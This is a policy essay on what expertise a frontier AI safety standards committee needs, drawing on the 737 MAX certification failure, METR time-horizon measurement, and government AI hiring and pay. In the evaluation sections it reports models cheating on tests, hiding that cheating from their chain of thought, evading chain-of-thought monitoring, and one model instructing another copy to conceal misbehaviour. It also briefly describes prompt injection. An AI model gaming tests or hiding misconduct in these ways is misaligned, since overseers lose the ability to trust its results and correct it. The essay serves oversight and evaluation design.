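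The FAA used to choose these engineers itself. In 2009 it moved large manufacturers to a system called Organization Designation Authorization, in which it authorised a unit within the company and the company chose and managed the unit's members. This made it easier for managers to pressure people who were supposed to be acting for the government. By 1993 the FAA was already delegating up to 95 per cent of its certification activities, according to the GAO.

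The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor caused flight control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds, where it could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and react within seconds.

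At the time, roughly 1,500 people worked in Boeing's certification unit, and about 45 worked in the FAA office that oversaw it. The FAA's whole certification service, which covered every American manufacturer, had about 1,300 staff.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019. It thought delegation could be safe if the FAA was sufficiently involved, but found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to independently assess how Boeing proposed to certify it. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some members of its certification unit.

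The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight test staff knew Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but key certification engineers told investigators that they did not. The officials who decided how much training pilots would need did not know either. Hiring more engineers would not necessarily have fixed this, because some of the knowledge was already inside the agency and did not reach the people who needed it.

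In September 2020 the House of Representatives' transportation committee published the harshest of the reports. The committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but the company did not tell the FAA. The committee also described cases in which the FAA had the expertise but did not act on it, because managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical specialists.

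A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary was much less critical. In January 2020, it reported that the certification system was effective and recommended keeping delegation, with improvements. Cost was a large part of the argument for delegation. In 2019, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, had told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

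The special committee was probably right that the FAA could not replace Boeing's engineers, but the other inquiries' findings do not depend on whether it could. They found a failure at the first step expected of an intelligent customer under GSG-12, noticing a problem. If FAA engineers had known about the stronger version of MCAS, they could have asked what would happen if its one sensor failed. Asking that question requires one or two people who understand flight controls, have the current design and are free to press the point.

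The ratio of 1,500 to 45 therefore matters less than it seems. A hundred more officials with the same outdated description of MCAS would have approved the same software. A frontier AI committee would make a similar mistake if it relied on a developer's account of last year's model to approve a testing standard.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and to check assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating the approval of critical design features. Both requirements add work for the FAA's own specialists.

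## What members of a frontier AI safety committee would have to know

To avoid the FAA's mistake with the 737 MAX, a frontier AI committee would need people with up-to-date knowledge of about nine subjects. They would have to know how developers train and alter models, how to test what a model can do, how far to trust results from small tests, how safeguards work, and how companies protect model files from theft. They would also have to know how to tell whether a model is misleading its testers, how to judge a written argument that a model is safe, how to investigate incidents, and what would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network.

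*Building AI Surge Capacity*, by the legal research institute LawAI, gives a similar list for a government responding to an AI emergency. The eight categories include testing models, storing model files securely and tracing harmful behaviour to its cause. Few people could cover more than two or three.

Members and their colleagues at home could learn some of these subjects from published papers. Others take practice with real models or depend on facts that only developers have. A few governments probably know more than developers about the threats themselves.

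### Training and statistics

A model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds. In the first stage of training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success.

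In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that all major general-purpose models were now trained with reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, and that the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs. A draft standard might identify dangerous models by the compute used to train them. A committee member who had read the article would know to ask about models that had improved in other ways.

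If reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing an automatic check, the model can learn to cheat, for example by finding a hidden answer key, as IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* explains.

A member can learn all this in a few weeks of reading. Published research is much less helpful for understanding a particular model, because developers seldom publish the data, practice problems and rewards they used to train it. They can also change a model after release by retraining it, altering which requests it refuses or giving it new tools.

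Statistics is probably the easiest of the nine subjects to staff, because some of the best data are public. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, publishes its code and raw results for a measure called the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software, to establish how long each one takes. The model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form:

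probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)ᵏ)

A larger k means success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the formula gives one half.

The estimate is poor if the test has too few tasks that the model fails. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, so the limit of its abilities was hard to determine. METR's estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

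Other people have found weaknesses in the measure by working from METR's data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time of horizons hardly changed, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A small state with a good university could nominate someone able to do this kind of work.

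### What takes practice with models

Running a good test is harder to learn from papers. Much of the skill is in elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and training to bring out what a model can do. METR first tries a new model on a small practice set, chooses software that gives the model suitable tools, and fixes failures unrelated to its ability. After the main test, several people check any suspicious runs. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

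Even careful testers can miss something the developer knows. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) is about a set of puzzle games on which the company's GPT-5.6 Sol had done surprisingly badly. One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long conversations. A government team that followed the benchmark's official set-up would have reported about a third of the score OpenAI got with both settings on, and might have had no reason to doubt the result.

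Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or having a second program block them. People test safeguards by attacking them. One common attack, indirect prompt injection, hides malicious instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the testing company Gray Swan tried 15 attacks of this type and put the probability of compromise at 94.3 per cent for one Nvidia model and 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A delegate who has never attacked a model can compare those two numbers but will find it hard to say whether the 15 attacks were good ones.

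States can gain at least some of this experience on models that anyone can use. They would have to keep practising, though, because safeguards can get worse from one version to the next. During development, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models became less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and the company had to adjust what the models refuse. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes OpenAI's report on this.

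Testers also have to notice when a model cheats. Hamin and Edelman, of the American AI institute, searched its old test records for cheating, which they define as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. Some models had looked up the answers online. Others had crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw in it. In at least 4.8 per cent of the records from the server test, the model had succeeded by cheating.

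In July 2026, CyberScoop reported that every model UK AISI had tested for cheating in hacking exercises tried to cheat. The models did not reliably report this when asked, and often did not mention it in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering. Somebody therefore has to go through the records of what a model did to find out whether it tried to cheat.

Published cheating rates are a poor substitute for that experience. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11 per cent of the time on a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and 4.1 per cent on one from Gray Swan. If a standard capped cheating at 5 per cent, the model would fail on the first benchmark and pass on the second.

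A model that behaves well because it recognises a test is even more worrying, since the result is then weak evidence of how it will behave in use. According to OpenAI's report, as Zvi quotes it, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Studying this properly takes experience with testing and the developer's cooperation. METR, for example, could read GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited chain of thought because OpenAI gave it special access.

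### What developers know and outsiders do not

If someone steals a model's weights, they can run it without the developer's safeguards. The general methods of protecting weights, such as access controls and secure data centres, are ordinary security engineering, and governments employ people who know it well. But only the developer knows where all the copies are and which employees can reach them. A committee could write a reasonable standard on weight security without those facts, but an inspector would need them to enforce it.

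After a model does something harmful, incident investigators need to find out whether the cause was its training, its instructions or some later change, and the developer holds most of the records. METR (2026) learned from OpenAI about internal incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. An AI incident inside a company may leave no trace outside it, whereas aviation investigators can usually start from wreckage and a publicly known crash.

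Committee members would also have to know about unreleased models, or they would be writing standards for products they had not seen. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found three unreleased models that were better than any the public had seen. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the company's own AI. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public version of METR's findings.

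A safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, brings together much of this knowledge. Other dangerous industries have long used safety cases. A committee member can learn the format from published work, but has to know the subject to find weak steps in the argument.

METR makes a small argument of this type in its discussion of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI caught and reported it, which METR took as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous behaviour, such as systematically seeking power. The weak step, as METR acknowledges, is the assumption that worse behaviour would be as visible. METR says it might become more concerned if future models appear to behave better, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It adds that an ordinary pre-release test can't settle this,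 because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Where governments know more

Governments know more than developers about some threats. A developer can test whether a model explains how to make a toxin, but probably does not know which step past attempts failed at, while an intelligence service might. Even a modest score could be alarming if the model helps with that step, and a high score might not matter much if the model only helps with steps that any chemist can manage.

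NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the American institute the lead on unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also directs CAISSI to develop methods and conduct evaluations with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies, whose specialists can use information that neither the public nor the developers have.

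Outsiders struggle with these judgements. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra's biological and chemical capabilities High. Zvi, who reads such reports closely, doubted they deserved the higher rating of Critical, but said he was not confident.

Classified knowledge is hard to use on an international committee, however, because a delegate may know that a threshold is too lenient and be unable to tell the other members why. They then have to trust her government or ignore her. Clearing new people also takes time. In the United States, a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive material can take from six months to over a year, according to LawAI, and only citizens can obtain one. A weapons specialist also needs a colleague who can test models, or she will not know whether they can provide dangerous help.

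### A threshold of 40 hours

Suppose a draft standard applies stricter duties to "any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours". The clause looks precise, and a delegate who knows what a time horizon is might well approve it.

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR reported three results:

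| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Do the stricter duties apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

So whether the clause applies depends on the scoring rule, and the clause does not specify one. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust.

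An example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length, succeeding honestly in six, failing in six and cheating in eight. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 6 out of 20, or 30 per cent. If the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating, it is 6 out of 12, or 50 per cent. If cheating counts as success, it is 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, so these tasks are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule, at it under the second and well within it under the third.

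METR's rule suits its purpose, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task. In a safety standard, the same rule would lower the score of a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly, and the model may escape the stricter duties as a result. A committee might also reasonably treat skill at getting around a test's rules as a reason for more supervision.

The committee also set the clause's threshold at 40 hours, although METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used. The clause doesn't specify whether the estimate or the top of its interval has to exceed 40 hours. If ErnestScribbler is right about the human times, a model measured at 40 hours could have a true horizon anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. METR also revises its methods. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results, and under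 this clause such a correction could immediately change a company's legal duties.

It is also unclear whether 40 hours marks a dangerous level. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that a horizon describes what a newcomer to a project could do in that time. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace workers or threaten humanity, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased. That seems too harsh on METR's main use of the measure, which is to compare models over time, but it is a strong objection to this clause, which depends on a link between the number and the danger.

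METR has since extended the test. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results on public models. The update included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks may eventually make 40 hours measurable. But when AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, the staff considered none of them useful, which suggests that a model could pass the threshold on software tasks and still have poor research judgement.

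A delegate could have found most of these faults without access to GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR published the three results and their intervals. She would have needed some statistics and the habit of asking how testers score cheating. Writing a better clause is harder, because she would have to name a version of the test, specify who decides what counts as cheating, and set out what happens if the result is outside the reliable range. Someone who has run such tests is much more likely to get those details right.

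She would also have depended on METR being able to publish. OpenAI reviewed the post under its agreement with METR and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### Two scores for one model

A test result can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test, as well as on cheating. In September 2026, the non-profit ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, and the difference came mostly from the harness.

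ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other uses features the developer designed for managing long tasks, so the model also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves. With that harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to none. A clause that applied to models scoring above 80 per cent would therefore cover Astra with only one of the harnesses.

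Both scores are valid. The standard harness is better for comparing companies on equal terms, while the developer's features give a better idea of what the model can do for a customer or an attacker. A safety threshold should probably use the higher score. Developers have commercial reasons to publish high scores, but if a high score brought extra duties, they would have a reason to argue for the standard harness.

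People who write about AI for a living have missed the distinction. A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without the caveat. The like-for-like scores were 7.8 per cent for Sol and 62.7 per cent for Astra, so a delegate who relied on the news would have greatly overestimated the progress between the two models.

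### How quickly the knowledge ages

In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was less than five times the bottom. Seven months later, the top of the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol was eight times the bottom by METR's standard method, and nearly 900 times the bottom if METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated. A delegate who had learned in 2025 that time horizons were a fairly good measure would have had out-of-date knowledge by the following summer.

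Forecasts have aged as badly. One research group used data up to April 2026 to predict how long a task models could manage without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was that the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The group later tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and estimated that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes (*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*). People monitoring a model have less to read when it can do more without writing out its reasoning.

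The IAEA's procedure takes at least 28 months to produce a Safety Guide. The horizons of recent models have doubled about every four months. If that continued for 28 months, they would grow by a factor of:

2^(28 ÷ 4) = 2⁷ = 128

A committee that proposed the 40-hour threshold when the best models could handle tasks of about 19 minutes would publish it just as the best models reached 40 hours. Progress on real work may be slower. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's own data, that models handle much shorter tasks inside those companies than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. But if the threshold were based on a benchmark, models would still pass it as soon as their benchmark results reached 40 hours.

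Some of what a member knows ages more slowly. Statistics and the chemistry of nerve agents hardly change, and security engineering changes over years. The knowledge that goes out of date within months is mostly about particular models and tests, such as which settings matter and how the latest models cheat, and people learn it by testing models. If a state trains a tester and then sends her to committee meetings full-time, she will still have good general judgement, but her facts will soon be out of date. She would do better to keep testing models in her own country between meetings.

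### Standards without numbers

A committee could avoid many of these problems by writing process standards, which specify the steps a developer should follow without setting numerical limits. Such a standard might require developers to test each model with its most effective settings, keep full records of the tests, have outsiders check those records for cheating, and report serious incidents within a fixed time.

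Standards like these require less knowledge of particular models and last longer. Hamin and Edelman's main suggestions, published in late 2025, were to review test records for cheating, close loopholes in the tasks and agree on what a model may do in each test. All three would have helped with GPT-5.6 Sol the following June. Many more states could judge such a draft, because their officials already know how to write reporting duties and inspect records. The IAEA's licensing guide, DS539, is a process standard too.

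But a process standard moves part of the problem to the people who enforce it. Suppose the standard requires "adequate elicitation". Before July 2026, a developer could have tested GPT-5.6 Sol with the official ARC-AGI-3 set-up, kept perfect records and reported a third of the score the model could reach. An inspector who knew only the procedure would have approved the testing. If national regulators enforced the standard, as in an ICAO-style system, each would need staff who could tell adequate testing from poor testing. With a numerical threshold, a few specialists can at least settle some of the difficult questions once for everybody.

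Process standards still need some numbers. The committee has to say which models the duties cover, and developers need to know which results oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release. If the standard lets each company decide which results those are, a developer can follow the whole procedure, find something alarming and release the model anyway.

The best arrangement is probably for the full committee to approve the process and a smaller group to set the numbers and revise them every few months. Most states could contribute usefully to approving the process. The smaller group would need people who are still testing current models, and it would have to publish its scoring rules and choice of harness with each number so that the rest of the committee could check it.

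## Why most frontier AI experts work for developers, and what hiring them costs

Any group that sets numerical limits for frontier AI needs people who have worked on current models, and companies make nearly all of those models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, lists 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them, or 91.6 per cent. Universities made one alone and five with companies. OpenAI released 19.

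The research group Epoch AI picks the models for this list by hand, so the list does not include every model, and many of the 95 are well behind the frontier. But the index shows that companies' models use the most computing power, so companies probably account for an even larger share of frontier models than of this list.

Most new specialists also join companies. Stanford HAI reports that 62.75 per cent of people who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2024 took jobs in industry, 31.59 per cent in universities and 1.96 per cent in government. The government share was nine people in the underlying survey, up from two in 2021.

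The share of new PhDs going to companies is not growing, though. Between 2022 and 2024, the number going into industry rose only from 280 to 288, while the number going to universities rose from 79 to 145. Governments also hire people without PhDs and people in mid-career, whom the survey leaves out. Still, a government that hopes to train its own experts from scratch starts with very few.

### What people learn from a training run

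Developers' staff have some tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a job and seldom write down. Training a frontier model produces a lot of it, because nobody can repeat the largest runs until they go right. Training runs for leading models have lasted more than 100 days and used tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

Engineers therefore start with small models. They compare data mixtures and settings, then estimate which will work best at full size, sometimes wrongly. During the main run they track the model's error in predicting text. If the error suddenly jumps, they have to decide whether to wait, skip some of the data or go back to an earlier saved copy. Later, in reinforcement learning, they find out which rewards the model has learned to exploit. People who have been through this several times know which warning signs matter. Much of what they know is about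 what failed, which companies have little reason to publish.

Companies also keep much of the written knowledge to themselves. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and made that code open source for only four. Stanford HAI also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts, such as the amount of training data, for several of their largest models.

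A committee member who has never trained a model can still judge a hacking test. She is at more of a disadvantage if the draft standard covers training itself, for example by specifying when a developer should pause a run to test for dangerous abilities. If a company objects that pausing would ruin the run, she can ask why, but she may not be able to tell whether the answer is true or just plausible.

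Some people outside the large companies have this experience. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights, because its developers chose and cleaned their data carefully. They would be useful on a committee, although people who train a small model well do not encounter all the problems of a very large training run.

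### Government pay and developer pay

The best public figures for British pay come from the AI Security Institute's August 2026 job advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The manager need not be a machine learning researcher, but the advert gives a pay scale covering five levels. Most offers are between £65,000 and £145,000.

UK AISI reaches those figures by adding a technical allowance to a much lower base salary. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, or 49 per cent of the total. At the three levels below, the allowance is 40 to 50 per cent of the total. The government also pays 28.97 per cent of the base salary into a pension, which adds about £21,600 at the top level.

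American law caps most federal employees' salaries at Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for the government's most senior appointees. The federal personnel office's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) puts that level at $197,200. The cap also affects nuclear experts. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), the last three steps of the highest grade all pay $197,200. If the usual increments continued, the last step would pay about $209,000.

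Agencies have some ways to pay more. Senior scientific posts can pay up to $228,000, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026). Bonuses can raise an ordinary employee's total pay to $253,100, the current top of the Executive Schedule, and OPM can approve higher pay for posts it considers critical.

Good figures for developers are harder to find. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, put the median pay of software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. He took the figure from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay, usually including shares. Taking $500,000 as the developer's figure and an exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound gives these ratios:

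| Government pay limit | Amount | Developer pay as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| US ceiling for most federal salaries | $197,200 | 2.5 |
| US ceiling for senior scientific posts | $228,000 | 2.2 |
| US ceiling including bonuses | $253,100 | 2.0 |
| UK AISI, top level | £145,000 (about $196,000) | 2.6 |

So an engineer at a developer earns roughly two to two and a half times as much as a government specialist could. This compares a typical developer employee with the best-paid officials, so the typical gap is wider. But shares in a private company can be hard to sell and may lose value, and the government figures leave out pensions. The $500,000 figure is for software engineers in general, not people who test models, and American pay is a poor guide to what a developer would offer in London. Mahmood works for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants the government to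 pay technical staff more.

The highest offers are an even poorer guide to what a standards committee would have to pay. Mahmood repeats a report that Meta offered individual recruits up to $1.5 billion, but no committee needs to outbid Meta for its most expensive researcher.

The total cost of matching ordinary developer pay is surprisingly small. To raise five specialists from the federal ceiling to $500,000, the American government would have to spend:

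5 × ($500,000 − $197,200) = about $1.5 million a year

Any rich state could afford that for a team supporting a committee member, but a whole institute would be harder to fund. Twenty people at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, the entire amount that the American AI institute received in the 2026 fiscal year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. For a small team, money is less of an obstacle than rules against paying a specialist more than nearly everyone above her. Britain's allowance raises pay without raising base salaries, although a ministry may still have trouble explaining it to its other staff.

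### From application to security clearance

A candidate for the UK AISI post submits a CV and a short note, then goes through a screening interview, a take-home work test and three more interviews. The work test and the technical interview about it help the institute judge ability directly. LawAI found in interviews with officials and outside experts that American agencies often struggle to do this. Agency recruiters tend to look for advanced degrees, which some excellent AI researchers lack, and may not know enough about the field to judge candidates in other ways.

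Even the faster American hiring routes usually take three to six months, and each has a drawback. One lets agencies borrow people from universities and non-profits and share the cost, but excludes companies. Another can bring in consultants from companies, but they are not allowed to do work that regular employees already do. A third allows a wider range of work but does not let an outside employer share the cost.

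Security checks can take even longer: a year or more for Top Secret clearance and several months for the lower Secret level. Some agencies grant interim clearances, which can save months, but others restrict interim holders so much that the clearance is of little use. Investigators also ask about past drug use, which LawAI warns may deter or disqualify candidates from Silicon Valley. People who change agencies can wait weeks or months for the new agency to accept their existing clearance.

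The citizenship rule has a larger effect on the number of candidates. In 2024, 55 per cent of people who completed US doctorates in AI software and related subjects were not US residents, according to Stanford HAI. Only citizens can get a full clearance, so more than half of these graduates are ineligible for classified government work that requires one, whatever it pays.

Britain is more flexible about nationality. UK AISI encourages people to apply even if they do not meet the civil service's standard nationality rules. But the post requires Security Check clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. A French researcher who has lived in London for six years may therefore be easier to hire than a British researcher who has spent that time working for a developer in San Francisco.

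A standards committee could avoid part of this problem. Its drafts would presumably be public or at least unclassified, as the IAEA's safety standards are, so members could discuss scoring rules or test records without a clearance. The state would need cleared staff mainly to check thresholds against secret information about weapons or hacking. Requiring clearance for the whole team would exclude good candidates for little benefit.

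### Shares in a developer

Developers pay their staff partly in shares or rights to future shares. Someone who leaves for government may lose the shares she has not yet received and have to sell those she already owns. For example, an engineer who resigns and loses $1 million in shares due over the next two years gives up about five years' pay at the federal ceiling, on top of the cut in her salary.

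American conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent officials from making decisions that affect their own wealth, which is a danger when they decide how strictly to test a company's models. But the rules deter people who would join for only a few months, because few will sell a valuable shareholding for such a short job. Some restrictions also continue after an official leaves government.

Agencies can more easily hire an expert with ties to a developer if they keep her out of decisions about that company or grant her a waiver. They can also appoint her as a special government employee, who may serve up to 130 days a year under somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules. Those rules generally don't apply to a contractor's staff as individuals, though the agency still has to consider the contractor's own interests.

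### Tours of duty, reserves and standing contracts

American officials have mostly responded by asking experts to serve for limited periods. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that the American institute needed the money to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". He acknowledged that experts in testing models could easily earn more in the private sector.

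The largest scheme of this kind is the US Tech Force, which the government announced in December 2025. It is meant to start with about 1,000 people on two-year contracts, with salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000, according to Global Government Forum's *US government launches Tech Force to bring in digital talent*. Most recruits are early in their careers, but some experienced managers will come on leave from technology companies. More than 20 companies are helping to recruit and manage the fellows, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025).

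The scheme was ambitious. Fortune (2025) reported that its organiser, Scott Kupor, wanted the first group in place by the end of March 2026. The previous administration's push to recruit AI specialists had hired about 250 people in a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*.

Even at full size, the Tech Force would give a frontier AI standards committee little help. Its fellows are supposed to modernise software in departments such as the Treasury, and most are too junior to have led a training run or designed a test of a model's dangerous abilities. They could help a department understand what a standard would require of it. The experienced managers might be able to judge a draft standard if any came from teams that build or test frontier models.

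A two-year fellowship is also short for this work. At the IAEA, a standard takes at least 28 months from proposal to publication, and committee members serve three-year terms. A fellow who arrived the day a standard was proposed would leave before it was published, and her replacement would have to explain someone else's choices.

A reserve would keep people available for longer. In a November 2025 report, LawAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a national AI reserve corps of specialists from companies, universities and non-profits. They would go through security checks in advance, train together perhaps twice a year, and stay in their normal jobs until the government called them up. Mahmood has proposed a similar part-time Tech Force Reserve that would start in the Pentagon.

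LawAI designed its reserve for emergencies, such as the theft of a model or an AI-assisted attack on the power grid, but the hours would also suit standards work. The IAEA planned about ten weeks of work for each outside expert drafting its reactor licensing guide, DS539. Those 50 working days are well within the 130 that a special government employee can serve in a year. An IAEA committee seat takes at most ten days of meetings. A reservist could do both and still spend most of the year working on current models, which would keep her knowledge current.

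LawAI suggests paying reservists government rates while they are on duty, with their employers making up the difference as far as the law allows, including in shares. That may be reasonable in an emergency, when the government needs help quickly. On a standards committee it would be a problem, because a developer would be topping up the pay of someone who was writing its obligations.

LawAI's other main suggestion is to sign contracts before they are needed. An expert on a "zero-hour" contract would have clearance and a building pass but would charge only for the hours she worked. FEMA, the American disaster agency, already contracts for some supplies and services before disasters happen. Without a contract in place, choosing a supplier under the normal federal rules can take two years.

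Agencies that hire outside testers still need officials who can question their work. Federal policy requires agencies to have employees who can evaluate a contractor's work and come up with alternatives, which is much the same requirement as the intelligent customer rule for nuclear regulators.

### Why people join anyway, and how long they stay

AI experts do not choose jobs on pay alone. Most of the 145 new AI PhD graduates who took jobs at universities in 2024 accepted lower salaries than companies pay, though some may not have had a company offer. UK AISI recruited as its chief scientist Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

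UK AISI's job advert shows what a government can offer instead of money. It promises staff the chance to test several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish and to pursue research without pressure to make a product, and direct contact with the prime minister's office. A university can offer similar freedom but usually not the same access, while developers can offer more computing power but less independence. The advert is meant to attract applicants, so it may overstate these benefits, and most governments could not offer them. A ministry without access to unreleased models would have to recruit on salary and the appeal of public service.

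The Tech Force received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, about 35 for each place, according to Mahmood. Filling in a form takes little effort, so this is better evidence of young technologists' general attitude to public service than of how many frontier specialists would accept the job. The agency offering the job also matters. Several researchers at frontier companies told LawAI that they would be less likely to join a reserve run by the Department of Homeland Security, because of its reputation for bureaucracy and their objections to its work.

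There is much less evidence on how long specialists stay. That same department hired about 50 people for its AI Corps in 2024. By November 2025 some of them, though LawAI does not say how many, had resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer to leave with pay. The corps's leader had gone to US Digital Response, a non-profit that helps governments with technology. Some of the departures had more to do with the new administration's efforts to shrink the government than with AI salaries, so they should not be treated as a normal rate.

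In remarks OPM published, Kupor said that many Tech Force fellows would probably move to private companies after two years. He also said he wanted talent to stay in government for the long term, but a two-year contract does little to achieve that.

How long specialists stay affects how much use a government gets from each post. Suppose recruitment takes six months, clearance takes another twelve after the specialist arrives, and she leaves after two years. The post then has a cleared specialist for 12 of every 30 months, or 40 per cent of the time. If she stays for five years, it has one for 48 of every 66 months, or 73 per cent. She can do plenty of useful work before she is cleared, but persuading her to stay three more years could be worth as much to the government as hiring a second person.

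Some turnover is useful. A tester who never leaves government may lose touch with how developers train their models, while one who returns after two years at a developer will know things nobody else in the ministry does. The officials who judge drafts and supervise outside specialists should probably stay longest. They need to remember why the committee chose a particular test, and developers are less likely to offer them half a million dollars a year.

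## What the British and American AI institutes have built

Britain and the United States each have a small government office that tests frontier models, and governments setting up a standards committee would probably look there first for members. Their results show that government staff can find faults that developers missed. There is much less evidence that they can write a standard. In 2026, the American government also quickly sidelined experts it had hired.

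### Staff, money and legal position

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It has £66 million a year and can award more than £15 million in research grants. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models.

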